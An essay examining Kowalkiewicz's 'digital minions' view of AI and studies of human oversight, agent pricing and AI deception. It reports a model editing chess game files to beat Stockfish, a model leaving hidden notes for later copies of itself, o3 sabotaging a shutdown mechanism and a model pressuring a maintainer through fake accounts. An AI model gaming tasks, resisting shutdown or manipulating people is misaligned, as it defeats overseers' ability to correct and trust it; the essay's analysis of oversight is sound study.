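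Several systems on the list also monitor for problems themselves. A fraud detector checks huge numbers of ordinary payments to find a bad one, and automatic braking acts when the driver has missed something. Kowalkiewicz's advice for generative AI instead gives people the job of spotting rare failures, which they are bad at. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes older research in which observers got worse at detecting a signal the rarer it was and the longer they watched. Firms can pay people to stay careful, but Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports that this costs more as AI improves.

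The list lacked a generative success, and since 2024 programming has become an obvious candidate. Coding agents now plan changes, edit files and run tests with little help. Because code is either right or wrong, researchers can measure how well people supervise these agents.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a mistake that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a mistake that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. In one task, the agent's code for totaling a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance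 should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent mistakes, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the compulsory check, but the extra checks were often too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements. These checks produced evidence of the mistake in 35 cases, and participants recognised it in 30.

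So the middle step of Kowalkiewicz's argument needs correcting. People can keep checking and still miss a mistake because their checks could not have revealed it. Telling staff to question the answers won't achieve much unless they know what to ask, and that seems to take skill in the work itself. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent mistakes and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The need for programming skill is a long-term problem for firms, since people who hand their programming to agents get less practice at it.

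Participants in the study may also have been more alert right after seeing failed checks. They fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in that second group, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks. The success rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Practice may explain part of the gain, but firms could easily give similar feedback by telling staff which of the outputs they approved later turned out to be wrong.

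People in this experiment missed plausible mistakes even though mistakes occurred in four of every six tasks. Supervisors who meet a mistake in only one of every two hundred tasks would probably do worse. However, little was at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more if the task had been serious.

### When a trusted system fails

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested people with medical training on an AI system that got steadily worse. The 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the system's advice. The researchers told them the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but in the experiment its advice was right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, then 60,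 50 and finally 0 percent.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent. Only six of the 48 later reported noticing that the system had become less reliable, though 18 did when asked directly about changes. Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, a strict way of making people question it. In the last block, this group scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for the others. Their first answers were still about as accurate as before, so they were abandoning correct answers after seeing wrong advice.

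The first block also weakens the case for putting a human in every loop. Participants would have scored 90 percent by accepting all the advice, but they overrode some of it and scored 81. In the last block, accepting everything would have scored zero. A human supervisor can therefore be worth having in case a system breaks down, but still make it less accurate when it is working well.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the work of supervision, using monitoring tools that track results across many patients. A doctor listens to one heart at a time, but a hospital could detect a drop in the system's accuracy by comparing its advice with later diagnoses. This is closer to how a company maintains a spam filter than to how a driver watches the road.

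Such counting is harder for agents because their work varies so much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes letting low-risk actions go ahead, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. It also recommends checkpoints from which people can undo an agent's changes, so they don't have to catch every mistake in advance. A firm that did this would still have Kowalkiewicz's human in the loop, but would interrupt them only for dangerous or hard-to-reverse decisions.

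## Since 2025: agents that compete, cheat and deceive

Approvals and checkpoints help a firm only if it can find out what its agents have done. In 2025 Kowalkiewicz warned that agents might deceive people to achieve their goals, which would make supervision much harder.

Kowalkiewicz had at least four speaking engagements that year. He spoke at the Australian cybersecurity conference AUSCERT in May, gave an online seminar for member companies of the MIT research centre in June, and was due to speak at Masters & Robots in October. He also spoke at Digital Edge, an event held by the Australian research firm ADAPT, which published a summary on 1 July. MIT and ADAPT reserve the full talks for members and clients, and Masters & Robots wrote its preview before he spoke, so the organisers' texts are better evidence of his topics than of his exact claims.

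### "Alien intelligence"

According to ADAPT's *The Economy of Algorithms, AI and the Rise of the Digital Minions* (2025), Kowalkiewicz described AI as an "alien intelligence" that goes beyond human expectations. He questioned measuring AI against human intelligence, since it keeps surpassing human benchmarks instead of just reaching them. In *The Rise of Digital Minions and How Algorithms Are Complicating Everyday Life*, Breen gives an example from the AUSCERT talk. Language models now routinely beat the average person at the divergent association task, which asks for words that are as unrelated as possible. That is some evidence of creativity, but a good business idea also has to work, which the task doesn't test.

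"Alien" fits Kowalkiewicz's earlier warning against humanising software better than "minion" does. He went on using both, even though people can roughly predict how a clumsy servant will fail but not how an alien will. Masters & Robots' *How to Win When Machines Do the Heavy Lifting* presented digital minions as competent only in very narrow tasks. That was already out of date for AI agents, since OpenAI had released a coding agent in May 2025 that could do complex, multi-step software work.

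Kowalkiewicz seems both more worried and more enthusiastic than he did in 2024. The software in his earlier stories mostly followed orders badly, and he joked about it. In 2025 he added agents that might deceive people, but he also urged companies to embrace AI's creative abilities. The MIT seminar was about using agents to automate decisions and improve customer service. Some of the change may come from the organisers, who were writing for executives and had talks to promote.

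Masters & Robots reported that Kowalkiewicz considered irrelevance a greater risk than losing jobs to AI, and that people could stay relevant by learning to manage the tools. For some workers, the two risks differ little. Breen's account of the AUSCERT talk mentions translators who lost their livelihoods as AI overtook their skills, and most of them could hardly have prevented this by managing the software better.

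### When agents trade with each other

In 2024 Kowalkiewicz described one program acting between a company and its customer. ADAPT reports that by 2025 he was telling businesses to prepare for bots that deal with other bots. His example was Claude, which can switch between conversation and structured data (fixed fields that another program can read). Such an agent could discuss a delivery with a customer in ordinary sentences, then send the item, quantity and price to a supplier's system.

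Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. One explanation is that the algorithms experiment too little. A program that cuts its price in a bad week and earns less may rarely try a low price again. If its rivals have had the same experience, prices stay high without any agreement. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

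This is harder to catch than the Amazon price war, where a seller noticed because the price had become absurd. Petrol that costs a few cents too much looks normal. A manager who watches the pricing program sees healthy profits and has no reason to step in.

Bargaining agents could cause a different problem by missing deals that would benefit both sides. Negotiators often do better if they are less desperate for a deal, and Hadfield and Koh note that owners can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for something that costs the seller $60 to supply, so any price in between benefits both. It could be sensible for the buyer to tell their agent never to go above $75, and for the seller to tell theirs never to go below $85, but if both agents obey, there is no sale.

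Hadfield and Koh also explain that agents' mistakes do little harm to prices in a large market if the mistakes are independent and cancel out. But if many agents share a bias, prices stop reflecting what people want. The shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested all favoured products in the top row, so their mistakes may well not cancel out.

### The model that cheated at chess

In 2025, by Breen's account, Kowalkiewicz cited research in which an OpenAI language model cheated at chess by editing the game files whenever it detected that it was losing. Neither Breen nor ADAPT identifies the research, but it resembles an experiment that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published in February 2025.

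Palisade told several language models to win as black against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. According to *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025), the models entered their moves through a shell, a program that runs typed commands, so they could also do other things on the computer. Some used Stockfish itself to find their next moves, and some overwrote the files that ran the game.

TIME reported that the researchers tested seven models. Schneier (2025), in *Entries Tagged "chess"*, gives the results of hundreds of trials with each. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of its trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11 percent. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not try unless the researchers gave them hints. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 percent of its trials. In one, it edited the file that stored the pieces' positions to give itself a dominant position, which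 made Stockfish resign.

If this is the research Kowalkiewicz meant, "whenever" is too strong. The model did not try to cheat in almost two thirds of the trials, and only about one in six of its attempts worked. The finished version, o1, never tried to cheat without a hint.

The design also made cheating unusually attractive because the models had almost no chance of beating Stockfish honestly. The experiment therefore can't show how often they would cheat in a game they could win. The instructions mattered too. Before changing the file, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". An explicit ban on touching the files might have reduced the cheating.

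Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* suggests that the cheating may stem from how developers train reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The training includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a specified result. If the reward depends only on the result, training can favour any method that achieves it, including an unfair one. This explanation does not require the model to have feelings about losing. López and Alfaro, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, criticised coverage that seemed to credit the models with a basic form of consciousness.

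Kowalkiewicz's own comment was more careful. Breen reports that he said at AUSCERT that the system carried out its order to win, "but in a way we didn't expect". That describes the experiment well, and it also explains why the experiment is weak evidence for his warning about deception. The model broke the rules of chess, but it wrote down its plan, and the researchers could read it.

### Would watching help?

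Other sources offer better evidence of deception. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Claude, expecting its memory to be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. In another experiment, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

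These cases fit the comparison with minions less well than the chess game does. A minion is clumsy or takes orders too literally, and the remedy is to watch it. In another of Kowalkiewicz's AUSCERT stories, which fits the comparison well, a camera meant to follow the ball in a football match kept following a referee's bald head, and anyone watching the broadcast could see the mistake.

The best reason to keep the comparison is that most failures are still of this kind, including some that look sinister. Someone told the chess model to win and left the game files within its reach. The person in charge needs to give a better order and lock the files, and the comparison keeps attention on that person. Calling this "cheating" encourages people to blame the software instead of whoever configured it. A manager doesn't need a theory of machine motives to see that an agent shouldn't be able to edit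 the figures the firm uses to judge it.

The case against is that supervisors need to be able to see the damage. In Kowalkiewicz's story about the minions who build a house, Gru comes back with his coffee and finds a fire. An agent that conceals its mistakes would show him a finished house and report that all went well. If an agent behaves well only because someone is looking, its good record under supervision is weak evidence of what it will do later.

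Better orders may not solve this either. ADAPT reports that Kowalkiewicz wants people to remain responsible for intent, meaning for deciding what the software should achieve. Hadfield and Koh explain why an agent may still pursue something else. Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it by rewarding answers that people rate highly. They can't specify the right reward for every situation, just as an employment contract can't cover everything that might come up at work. Training can produce behavior that nobody ordered, even by accident. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also advised someone with marriage troubles to hire an assassin.

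The comparison therefore still works for bots and for agents that make honest mistakes. It is a poor guide to an agent that can hide what it does, because the precaution it suggests is the one such an agent can get around.

As ADAPT put it, Kowalkiewicz proposed transparency and "continuous human oversight". A supervisor who reads only the agent's reports gains little by spending more time on them, so an independent record is more useful. In the chess experiment, a separate list of every move would have exposed the tampering, because replaying those moves would not have produced the altered position. Similarly, a firm can have its bank, rather than the purchasing agent, report what the agent spent.

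Even people who are paying attention and haven't been deceived need a way to intervene. In a newsletter post titled "Does It Work in a Cave?", Kowalkiewicz describes thousands of customers who woke at three in the morning in $2,000 smart beds that had overheated. They couldn't cool the beds down because there was no override.

### Hallucinations as strategy

Engineers use the word "hallucination" for something a language model makes up and presents as fact. In 2024 Kowalkiewicz told people to check for such errors. In 2025 he also defended them as speculative ideas that can lead to new products or plans. "Every good strategy started as a hallucination in somebody's mind", he said at AUSCERT, adding that chief executives were beginning to use them to imagine less obvious futures. Breen's report suggests this could give small businesses ideas and perspectives they couldn't get before.

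This is less of a reversal than it sounds, since he had already recommended generative AI for brainstorming and used it for scenario planning. It also confuses imagining a product with making up a fact. A founder who imagines a product knows that it doesn't exist yet, but when a model makes up a $4 billion market, the figure reads as if someone had measured it. A plan can easily contain both an invented product that may be worth pursuing and an invented figure that is wrong.

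The defence works if someone treats every output as a guess and tests the promising ones. But a model can produce a hundred guesses in the time it takes to test one.

### Cheap output and expensive checking

Kowalkiewicz discussed this cost in the April 2026 episode of *AI at Scale*, a podcast from the energy-management company Schneider Electric. According to the company's summary, *When AI algorithms become economic agents*, he argued that AI output is getting cheaper and more plentiful, while quality, trust and validation have become the most expensive parts of producing anything with AI. The summary also says that returns on AI remain hard to measure and that thinking optimised for algorithms can erode judgement. The warning about judgement is in tension with his praise of hallucinations.

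He also said that leaders should treat AI as an economic agent and not just as a technology. This goes further than "minion", because economists usually assume that an agent has its own aims rather than its master's. For a firm, this probably means that software which can spend money needs a budget, limits and a named person responsible for it.

Programming is a good place to test the claim about validation, because companies keep records of both the writing and the checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A merged pull request is a proposed change to the code that the company has accepted.

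The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 14, while those colleagues go from 10 to 12. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.4 and the colleagues' by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.4 divided by 1.2, a rise of about 17 percent instead of 40.

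Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept growing with practice. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. The added pull requests were larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Kowalkiewicz and colleagues warn that the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The company also put no limit on AI spending, which makes it a favourable case.

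The study supports Kowalkiewicz on one important point, that checking became the scarce resource, because the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. But the company did not spend much more human effort on each check. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat.

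Automated review may be good enough, in which case validation is getting cheaper too and Kowalkiewicz is wrong about where the cost lies. Or the company may be checking too little and not yet have found the mistakes. Developers only reverse a change after someone notices a problem, and in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues most silent mistakes got through. The flat figures make the first explanation more likely for ordinary bugs, but rare, serious bugs might not turn up within ten months.

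Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose 2026 research MIT Sloan reported, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Slow checking could explain some of the gap between code and releases. It can't easily explain the downloads, because released software has usually passed its tests. Their result is better support for Kowalkiewicz's point about returns. A firm that counts code will see a large increase, even though it may gain very few customers. The company that He and colleagues studied had the same problem, because its official measure recorded the extra output but not the change in who was reviewing it.

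### Swarms of small rivals

The podcast summary ends with a prediction that a firm's next competitor may be a swarm of small players, or of AI agents, "coordinating at scale". The low cost of output makes this plausible. A few people with agents can now write software, run a shop and answer customers, which used to take a company. HustleGPT was an early attempt at something similar, though few of its ventures earned anything.

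However, if trust and validation are as expensive as Kowalkiewicz says, they favour large firms. An established company can spread the cost of checking over millions of customers, who already know its name. Each member of a swarm has to earn trust separately or rely on a platform such as Amazon for it, which would then hold much of the power. And if hundreds of small sellers use agents that settle on the same prices, customers face something close to a cartel, and the swarm may compete with the big firm much less than hundreds of independent sellers would.
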